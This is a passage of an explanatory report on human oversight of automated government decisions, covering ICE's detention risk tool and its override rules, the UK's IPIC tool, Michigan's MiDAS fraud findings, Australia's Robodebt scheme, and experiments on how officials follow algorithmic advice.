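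### How the tool reaches a recommendation

The law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain convictions. ICE can choose whether to detain others, and the tool's recommendation matters most in those cases. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) explain how the tool works, using more than 1,700 pages they obtained through information requests and a lawsuit.

An officer checks the person's records and interviews her about matters such as her health and family. The tool, which ICE took nationwide in January 2013, then calculates two scores:

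- **Danger to the public.** The tool adds points for charges and convictions, with more for serious or recent ones. It also adds points for suspected gang membership.
- **Risk of flight.** The tool adds points for signs that someone may disappear, such as having no stable address, and subtracts them for ties such as a child who is a US citizen.

It converts each score to low, medium or high and combines the two. The original version could recommend release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release) or detention without bond. It could also make no recommendation and return "supervisor to determine".

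Suppose police stop a man for driving without a licence and hand him to ICE. He has one earlier conviction, for the same offence, from three years ago. Under the 2013 rules each traffic offence adds two points, so his danger score is 4, which counts as low. His flight score is reduced because he lives with his family (−1), has been at the same address for years (−1), has a child who is a citizen (−2) and carries valid identification (−1). The total of −5 is just low enough to count as low risk, and the tool recommends release.

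The officer records whether she agrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The supervisor sees the risk levels but does not have to open the factors behind them. She must write a justification if she rejects the recommendation, but not if she accepts it or if the tool has left the decision to her.

Evans and Koulish also asked for the data supporting the choice of factors and their weights, but received none. Without evidence that the scores predict flight or crime, nobody can say how often the recommendations were right.

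### How often staff departed from it, and in which direction

*U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a review by DHS OIG, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), covers 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to December 2013.

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Staff chose something harsher | Staff chose something more lenient |
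|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | Not possible | 2,383 (2%) |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 42,957 (66%) | 4,002 (6%) |
| Release | 1,558 | 519 (33%) | Not possible |
| None (supervisor to determine) | 41,971 | – | – |

Staff overrode the tool in 49,861 cases (21.9%), and 87% of those overrides made the outcome harsher. Nearly all the harsher overrides changed detention with bond to detention without bond.

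This does not prove that staff were too severe, because some overrides corrected a mistake in the tool's rules. According to Evans and Koulish, the most common reason for overrides in early 2013 was expedited removal, a fast procedure in which officers can order deportation without a hearing. The law required detention in these cases, but the tool recommended bond. ICE fixed the rule later that year.

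The second most common reason was drink- or drug-driving. In roughly 30% of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused the bond that the tool had recommended. ICE had told staff that the tool did not replace local guidance on bond, so these overrides may show only that an office's usual practice was stricter than the tool's recommendations.

### How ICE lowered the override rate

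In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring. It told its field offices that the new rules would bring recommendations closer to the decisions staff were already making and reduce the need for overrides. The override rate fell to 7.6% between January and August 2014.

One change lowered the maximum score for "low danger" from 4 to 3. The driver in the example, who had 4 points, became a medium danger, and the decision was now left to the supervisor. A supervisor who detained him in 2013 had to justify overriding the tool, but in 2014 the same decision didn't count as an override and needed no justification.

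Other changes favoured release, such as giving family ties more weight. ICE said the new scoring better matched its enforcement priorities, and that some overrides were desirable because supervisors need discretion. But DHS OIG observed that ICE was measuring whether the tool agreed with decisions officers would have made anyway. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool had recommended their release, or how often judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release.

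ICE replied that it had not designed the tool to predict judges' rulings. That is a fair answer about the rulings, but it does not cover people who abscond, because the tool is supposed to measure flight risk.

In February 2015 ICE rewrote the scoring again to match the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 received 14 flight points, enough on their own for a high rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond. But most traffic offences now scored zero, so the tool would again have recommended releasing the driver.

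### The 2017 change

In June 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment tool, as Reuters reported a year later. DHS said the change brought the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on border security (Defense One, 2018). The order called for an end to "catch and release" (ABA Journal, *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*). An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the tool, according to a passage quoted in a letter from ICE (2018).

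*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* reports that the 2015 and 2017 changes together left detention without bond as the tool's only substantive recommendation. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a statement that the tool could still advise on bond, which conflicts with Evans and Koulish's account of the 2015 rules.

The table below shows how the four sets of rules apply to the driver. The last row assumes that the tool recommended detaining him and did not leave the choice to the supervisor.

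| Rules in force | Recommendation | What the supervisor must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Release | Detaining him |
| 2014 | None | Neither decision |
| From February 2015 | Release | Detaining him |
| From June 2017 | Detain | Releasing him |

After ICE changed the recommendation, releasing a person took more work than detaining them. Staff still followed the same neutral-sounding rule, which required them to explain a decision only when they disagreed with the recommendation.

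### Did the software cause the fall in releases?

In New York, the share of people ICE released on bond or on their own promise to appear fell from about 30–40% in 2013–2014 to about 1–2% in 2018–2019. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit Velesaca v. Decker used these figures, which come from an analysis of ICE data summarised in Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf*.

The software is unlikely to explain most of that fall. According to the Inspector General, ICE released 19,586 people without bond in 2012–2013, and the tool had recommended release for only 1,039 of them (5%). Staff were evidently willing to release people without the tool's recommendation. The 2014 scoring probably made release recommendations more common, so losing them would have mattered more by 2017. Even then, a supervisor could still have overridden the tool.

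In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Hellerstein summarises the plaintiffs' claim that from mid-2017 the New York office had a policy of holding without bond virtually everyone it arrested, including people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. An unannounced policy like this would have cut releases whatever the tool recommended. Since the alleged policy and the software change began at about the same time, the New York figures alone are not enough to separate their effects. Comparing New York with other field offices might separate them, because those offices had the same software. If they kept releasing many people, local policy would be the better explanation.

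National figures are even less helpful. *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, an NYCLU complaint, cites Reuters in reporting that the number of people without a criminal record whom ICE booked into detention tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. But bookings rise whenever ICE arrests more people, even if it releases the same share of them. The total also includes the months before June, during which the tool could still recommend release.

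### The New York ruling

ICE denied having a no-release policy and argued that its officers used their discretion in every case. On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, he told the New York office to stop following the policy and resume assessing whether each person's flight risk or danger justified detention, as it had before June 2017.

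In December the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce that order. In their motion, published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), they reported that ICE's own witness had testified that the agency had not identified or changed any substantive policy or practice to comply. ICE was still using the version of the tool it had modified in June 2017. The plaintiffs added that this version rated significantly more people as risks, so the change went beyond removing one recommendation.

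If the plaintiffs' account of the testimony is accurate, staff were under a court order to judge each person individually but had a tool that could never recommend release.

### What is known of the tool's recent use

The tool's exact role in 2026 is uncertain because the most detailed recent evidence is an Inspector General's report from June 2024. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, ICE had not run the assessment for 33% of the people it detained. Nine of its 25 field offices had completed less than 75% of the assessments they should have.

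In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, or 3.5%, according to The Blaze's *ICE released over 11,000 'high flight risk' illegal aliens*. The tool had rated 328 of them as a high danger to the public. The override rate was similar in 2012–2013, although the scoring was different. Staff then released 3.3% of the people whom the tool had recommended detaining with or without bond.

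The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that in roughly 70% of cases, officers had not sufficiently justified releasing someone against the recommendation. In one record, the officer wrote only that the person was being released, according to NTD's *Federal Watchdog Outlines Raft of Problems With Immigration Enforcement*. Staff who knew that nobody would reject such an explanation could write one in a few seconds, so the requirement to explain was not much of an obstacle or a safeguard.

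ICE promised formal guidance and stronger justifications by November 2024. The Inspector General has closed its recommendation that ICE adopt a formal policy for the tool, but its recommendation that ICE put a single office in charge of the tool remains open. OMB presumes that immigration risk assessments are high-impact, so ICE would also have to train the tool's reviewers unless it rebuts that presumption.

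### The Home Office tool

The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It picks out migrants and recommends them for particular decisions or enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The campaign group made information requests for a year before it received any documents about the tool.

Those documents include manuals for caseworkers and managers and a training guide, all listed as attachments to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). According to EIN (2025), a British immigration-law website, the documents show a built-in bias towards accepting IPIC's recommendations. A form that requires reasons only from officials who reject a recommendation would create such a bias. The evidence on IPIC is weaker than the evidence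 on the ICE tool, because EIN relies on the Guardian's reporting, while Evans and Koulish take the rule on explanations directly from ICE's reference guide.

The government says IPIC makes the work more efficient by guiding caseworkers on what to deal with first (Eastern Eye, 2024). Critics quoted in the same article fear that caseworkers will rubber-stamp its suggestions. The ICO, the data protection regulator, ruled in a decision notice that the Home Office may keep parts of the documents secret to protect immigration controls.

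The efficiency argument is sound if IPIC only sorts a queue, since an official then looks at each case afresh and a bad ranking mainly wastes time. It doesn't answer the criticism if IPIC recommends an action and officials find it easier to accept the recommendation than to reject it. The Home Office could settle this by publishing how often officials reject each kind of recommendation and how long they spend on cases where they accept one.

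### How effort changes the override rate

An agency determines how easy each answer is to give when it chooses the default and decides who must write an explanation and whose approval an official needs. Under ICE's 2015 rules, for example, a supervisor who wanted to detain someone only for abusing a visa needed permission from the head of the field office.

Making overrides take more work can greatly reduce their number, even if staff training and judgment stay the same. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor reviews 100 recommendations and has doubts about 30. She has strong doubts about ten and is right in nine of those cases, moderate doubts about another ten and is right in six, and slight doubts about the last ten and is right in three. The more work an override takes, the stronger her doubts must be before she acts.

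| What an override takes | Doubts she acts on | Override rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click | All | 30% | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| A written explanation | Strong and moderate | 20% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| An explanation and a director's approval | Strong only | 10% | 9 | 1 | 8 |

An agency that judged its training by override rates would mistake this supervisor for three very different ones. The example also shows that requiring some effort can be useful, because it discourages overrides based on a hunch. In the last row, though, she leaves six errors that she would have corrected if she had only had to explain her decision.

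The table does not account for the direction of the errors. If the tool only ever recommends detention, only release takes extra work, and the mistakes she lets stand will be unnecessary detentions by ICE. An agency could avoid this by asking for a short reason for either answer, but that takes more time, and staff may paste the same sentence into every case. The agency could instead require an explanation only for the decision that does more harm when wrong, whatever the tool recommends. Under all four sets of rules, a supervisor would then have to justify detaining the driver.

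### When the policy and the file disagree

Evans and Koulish describe a hard case from an ICE training manual. A man has visible gang tattoos, and investigators identified him as a gang member during a raid. The officer concludes that he was closely involved with the gang in his teens but has since distanced himself to support his siblings. The manual instructs her to score him as a gang member anyway. In 2012, that added seven points to his score and made him a medium danger. By 2015, it added nine, which made him a high danger and led to a recommendation to detain him without bond.

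The officer should follow the scoring instructions, record that she disagrees with the recommendation, and cite her evidence, such as the date of the person's last known contact with the gang. Her supervisor can then judge whether that evidence is convincing. Leaving the gang box empty to get the result she prefers would hide the disagreement from her supervisor.

The supervisor's options depend on the law that applies to the man. If a statute requires detention, his low risk is not a reason to release him. But she should check that the statute covers him, because Evans and Koulish found that the tool wrongly treated some removal charges related to domestic violence as requiring detention. ICE's training told officers to consult the agency's lawyers when mandatory detention applied to someone especially vulnerable. Consulting them is also sensible whenever the legal category is in doubt.

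When ICE had a choice about detention, the New York injunction required it to assess whether a person's own flight risk or danger justified detaining them. That was a preliminary order about one office in 2020, and officials have to apply current law. Under that standard, though, neither an enforcement priority nor a score that reflects one is evidence about the man himself. If ICE has a choice in his case, the supervisor should decide from the file and release him if it shows that he is unlikely to flee or hurt anyone.

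Neither of them can solve the problem with an override if their office has forbidden all releases, but they can record their objection and take it to the agency's lawyers. Outside review is a weak substitute because detainees must request a hearing before an immigration judge, and many have no lawyer. The judge does not see the tool's result, so a hearing may free someone without anyone learning that the recommendation was wrong.

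## Unemployment fraud and welfare debts: systems that took staff out

An ICE supervisor could reject the tool's recommendation, but in Michigan, from 2013 to 2015, software accused people of unemployment fraud without any official looking at the case. In Australia, from 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme billed people for welfare debts that many of them did not owe. Both systems applied rules that people had written and repeated the faults in those rules across many thousands of cases.

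### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The $52 million system was meant to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some dating from as early as 2007.

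The software compared the work and pay a claimant had reported with what her employer had reported, and flagged the case if they did not match. It then inferred fraud from the mismatch or from the claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that the fraud finding followed "very quickly and without any human intervention". The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much would owe a $4,000 penalty on top of the $1,000, plus interest.

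A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Northern Express describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The state wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment by two, but her employer reported what she actually earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $200 the next, for example, she would have reported $150 for both. Her total was right, but neither week matched, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned only at the end what she had supposedly done wrong.

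Silence is weak evidence too. Someone who claimed benefits in 2007 could easily have moved house before a questionnaire arrived years later.

In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average. The fund that received the penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to state budget analysts cited by MIRS News Service. Managers could have read both increases as signs that the software was catching more cheats.

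Few people were in a position to notice the problem. Gray told Michigan Public (2015) in a second interview that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. The remaining staff also had a backlog. According to a September 2014 report quoted in Government Technology, work on cases from the old computer system made up 33% of the agency's workload.

### What the state's reviews found

The agency first re-examined 22,427 findings that the software had made on its own. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). People usually quote this as MiDAS's error rate, but it covers only the first batch.

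The agency finished a larger review in August 2017, which also covered cases that had gone to an investigator. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The numbers in the last column are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
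|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

If the 40,195 findings include the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the others, which is still very high.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud. The software had often found a real overpayment and wrongly treated it as proof of dishonesty. In other cases there was no overpayment. An employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks when she claimed benefits.

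The review excluded 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. Those cases were only about 7% of all fraud findings from the period, so an agency that relied on appeals to find the fault would have learned nothing about the other 93%.

### How much difference the investigators made

The 41-point gap between the two groups suggests that a human step helped, but it doesn't show by how much, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. The 22,589 cases would not include anyone an investigator had cleared.

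This omission could hide a lot of good work by the investigators. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases sent to them were wrong accusations, the same rate as for the software alone, and that they upheld all 15 correct ones. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, they must have upheld about 12 of the 85 wrong accusations and dismissed the other 73. That would make h in the override arithmetic about 86%, which is excellent, even though nearly half of the people they penalised were not fraudsters.

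Conversely, cases that went to investigators may have been stronger from the start, for instance because they involved larger sums or clearer evidence. The investigators could then have approved every accusation and still had a lower error rate than the software. To tell these explanations apart, the state would have to publish how many cases the investigators dismissed and how the software chose which cases to send them. Assigning cases to investigators at random would have made the comparison more reliable.

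Either way, officials reviewed about 9,900 wrong findings and failed to catch the errors. The most likely reason is that investigators accepted the premise built into the software, that a mismatch indicates fraud. An investigator who phones the employer, confirms the wages and upholds the finding has checked the amount carefully, but not whether the claimant made an honest mistake. More time or better access to records would not help her much unless she also checked for that.

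The 44% figure also comes from the agency's review of its own earlier decisions, done under political pressure to correct its mistakes. An independent reviewer might have reversed more or fewer findings.

### Lawsuits and reforms in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and only trained staff have made them since, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This removes the worst part of the process, but staff had also taken part in the 22,589 cases, so the reform's success depends on whether the training teaches them to look for evidence of intent.

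Claimants sued the state in both federal and state courts. In a Guardian article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a lawyer in a federal class action accused the state of "literally balancing the books" on the backs of the poorest and jobless. Michigan agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, Bridge Michigan reports. It also began refunding $20.8 million after its review, although Democratic legislators objected that the refunds did not cover families' court costs and late-payment charges. In 2022 the state agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a state class action.

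MiDAS stayed in use for other tasks. In November 2022 the agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace it with a $78 million system called uFACTS, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023). The agency expected the new system to take two years to implement.

### How Robodebt created a false debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only the annual total an employer had paid them. Robodebt divided that total evenly between fortnights, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

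Suppose a student works from July to December and earns A$13,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses the job, claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the tax office has a single figure of A$13,000 for all 26 fortnights.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
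| Earnings she reported while on benefit | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |

The system now shows A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, she appears to have received A$200 too much each fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. This example uses an illustrative benefit rule and the real penalty rate.

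The result depended on the dates the employer gave. If the student's employer had listed her as working only from July to December, the system could have spread her wages over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give more precise dates than the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially bad for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

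### The checks that the department removed

The Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, investigated the scheme. The overview of its report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the process changed.

Previously, a mismatch only started an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year that were most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide details of its payments to the person. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that it matched their real income.

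Under Robodebt, the department could treat the tax figure as proof, and the person had to disprove it. This sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. If the person did not reply, or did not provide details the department accepted, the system averaged the income and raised a debt.

Replying could also backfire. The student in the example might log in, see her employer's name and the A$13,000 figure, and confirm them because they were correct. The system would then use her answer to raise the false debt, without having warned her.

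The department deliberately kept staff out of the process because it could not otherwise achieve the savings it had promised. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told officers to direct callers to the website. By September 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files that officers had once reviewed in a year. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

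Putting staff back would not have been enough. The scheme began with a manual version, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* counts as part of Robodebt. The officers handling those cases too relied on the tax figure to raise a debt when nobody replied.

### Why the objections changed nothing

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The law required the department to use actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. One official drafted an email saying the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", but the final wording was milder, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

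In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the submission to Cabinet said it would not. The submission also did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the submission. Cabinet approved the scheme without seeing the lawyers' advice, which had been correct.

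Frontline staff also objected. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about the false debts that averaged data would create. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in 2017 after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded. Taylor understood the fault and reported it, but she could not make her managers stop the letters.

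Outside checks failed in other ways. After newspapers reported many false debts around Christmas 2016, the department paused the online system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the system. Social Services got new advice from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no legislation or case law, and the Royal Commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

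When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, Social Services handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was consistent with the law, and the system resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to The Mandarin, Wilson had raised concerns about averaging when the departments were developing the proposal.

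A tribunal that heard welfare appeals also rejected averaging in many decisions. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept raising debts against others in the same way. It stopped only in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

### Repayments and compensation

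According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. An initial class-action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million.

Documents that emerged from the Royal Commission then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

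People who repaid an averaged debt they did not owe can receive a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm. Others who suffered a loss can receive A$1,000. Those with larger claims can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People can also claim if the death of someone close to them made them mentally ill and a false debt materially contributed to that death. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

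TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion in total. That figure appears to include unpaid debts that were cancelled, since the refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion.

### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations about warnings from staff. It said Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, should consult frontline staff when it designs a programme, and its managers should review and respond to their feedback. The department should have draft legal advice finalised within three months or record why it was not. Advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal.

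The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman, which address the two deceptions it found, are now in place. It cleared the other four people it investigated. It referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. The public service commissioner found in 2024 that two former heads of Human Services had breached their duties. One of them, Kathryn Campbell, had failed to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers, The New Daily (2024) reports.

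Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them and a body to audit them. Public consultation on the framework ended in January 2025, but by November 2026 the government had not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision, explain the reasons and let them ask for a review.

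The same article describes a current tool that sets the level of home care for older people. It often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its results.

### Correcting a case and stopping a system

An override corrects only one case, so when a rule is wrong, staff have to catch the same mistake every time the software repeats it. Suppose that each week a system creates 10,000 false debts and 100 officers can correct 20 each. Even if every override is right, 8,000 false debts will remain. Hiring more officers would help, but suspending the rule would prevent all 10,000.

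Michigan and Australia needed different remedies. Michigan's investigators could reject an accusation, but many seem to have accepted the idea behind it, so they needed a better test for fraud. Australian lawyers and compliance officers already knew that averaging was wrong, so training them to recognise errors would have achieved little. They needed a way to make someone with authority pause the scheme, or at least answer them in writing.

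An agency could provide this with a stopping rule. Each month, experienced staff would independently review 50 random findings before any letters went out. If more than five were wrong, the agency would have to suspend automatic findings until it had fixed the cause. At MiDAS's error rate, a typical sample would have contained more than 40 wrong accusations. A system with a 2% error rate would be suspended by chance in fewer than one month in 1,000. The threshold of five is illustrative, and an agency should set it lower where errors do more harm.

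Reviewers must also check whether the facts support the decision. In Michigan, that would have meant looking for evidence that the claimant intended to deceive the agency, and in Australia, comparing the averages with real payslips. Both systems could have passed a review that checked only whether the software had matched the records and done the sums correctly. VA's summary sheets passed a similar test when its staff checked whether the software worked as designed.

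The managers who promised the savings should not make the decision to suspend. Human Services had based its budget case on raising debts with little human involvement, so its managers had a strong incentive to treat warnings as obstacles. An inspector general or another official outside the programme would be better placed to enforce the rule.

OMB's safeguards probably would not cover a federal version of MiDAS or Robodebt, because both were rules-based. An agency that uses such software to make up for recent staff cuts would have to set its own stopping rule and keep enough experienced staff to do the reviews.

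## Experiments on how officials use algorithmic advice

Michigan's investigators approved about 9,900 wrong fraud findings, but the state's figures do not show how many other wrong findings they caught. Researchers can measure both the errors people approve and the errors they catch in an experiment, because they control the advice and can compare what similar people decide with different advice or none. The results look contradictory. In some experiments people copied biased advice, in others they ignored advice that would have helped them, and in a large trial with real college applications, which score staff saw made little difference.

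### Following an algorithm or a human expert

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, here meaning a tendency to defer to software more than to other people. Participants read a prediction of teachers' performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

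The researchers found no sign that people trusted software more than a human expert among 605 members of the public, another 904, or 1,345 civil servants. But participants could still have trusted both too much. If an examiner accepts a program's wrong denial, the claimant is still wrongly denied, even if the examiner would have accepted the same denial from a colleague.

The experiment with 904 people also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype, by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

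Selective adherence can make a fair system's results unfair. Suppose a program wrongly flags 50 minority applicants and 50 majority applicants for fraud. Staff clear 15 of the minority applicants and 30 of the majority applicants. They have corrected 45% of the errors, but 35 of the 55 people still wrongly flagged are from the minority.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because they relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no similar group of civil servants from before the scandal to compare them with. Civil servants may differ from the public, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. If the scandal was the reason, the effect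 could fade as staff forget the scandal or new people replace them.

*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes another Dutch experiment, in which police officers received recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. This tendency is broader than selective adherence, because the judgment need not involve a stereotype. Officers who think for themselves can reject bad recommendations, but if they follow only advice they already agree with, the software cannot correct their mistakes.

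### Recruiters and bankers with fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first collected data from 528 people who acted as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

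Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if their chosen applicant had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Some chose without a model. Others also saw grades from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which ignored both. The researchers told these participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

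The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. They did not follow either model closely. Even when a model's recommendation for one applicant was strongest, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| | Bankers: average repayment | Bankers: if they had followed the model | Recruiters: average sums solved | Recruiters: if they had followed the model |
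|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Discriminatory model | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without a model, the professionals did no better than random selection of applicants. With one, they improved little or not at all. They would have done better by always following the model, so this is a case of under-reliance.

The advantage of following the models is probably overstated, though, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants that the professionals chose between. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, acknowledges that the researchers had no separate test group and may have overestimated how well the models would predict repayment by new applicants, which is what a real bank needs.

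The professionals relied little on the models, but this did not protect applicants from discrimination. Without advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. The discriminatory model moved their choices towards men and further away from Italians. The team's conference paper describes a reversal into discrimination against women, but the detailed analysis in its report describes a smaller bias against men overall, with a reversal among male participants.

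Even a weak influence can do harm across many cases. Suppose a model recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, and its advice raises his chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%. Recruiters would choose 550 men and 450 women. They would have overridden the model 450 times, so an agency that looked only at its override rate would see no sign of undue influence.

The experiment offers mixed evidence on selective adherence. Men shifted their choices further than women did towards the male applicants that the discriminatory model favoured. The report gives contradictory results for nationality, describing a stronger effect among Italians in one passage and among Germans in another. In the most direct test, the preferences participants had stated beforehand influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

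The professionals who reported relying on the model were no more likely than the others to have followed it. An agency therefore can't find out how much its staff depend on a system just by asking them.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. They also pointed out that they never learned whether their decisions or the model's had been right. Without that feedback, they had little reason to trust a model that could have improved their results.

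### When people and AI together do worse than AI alone

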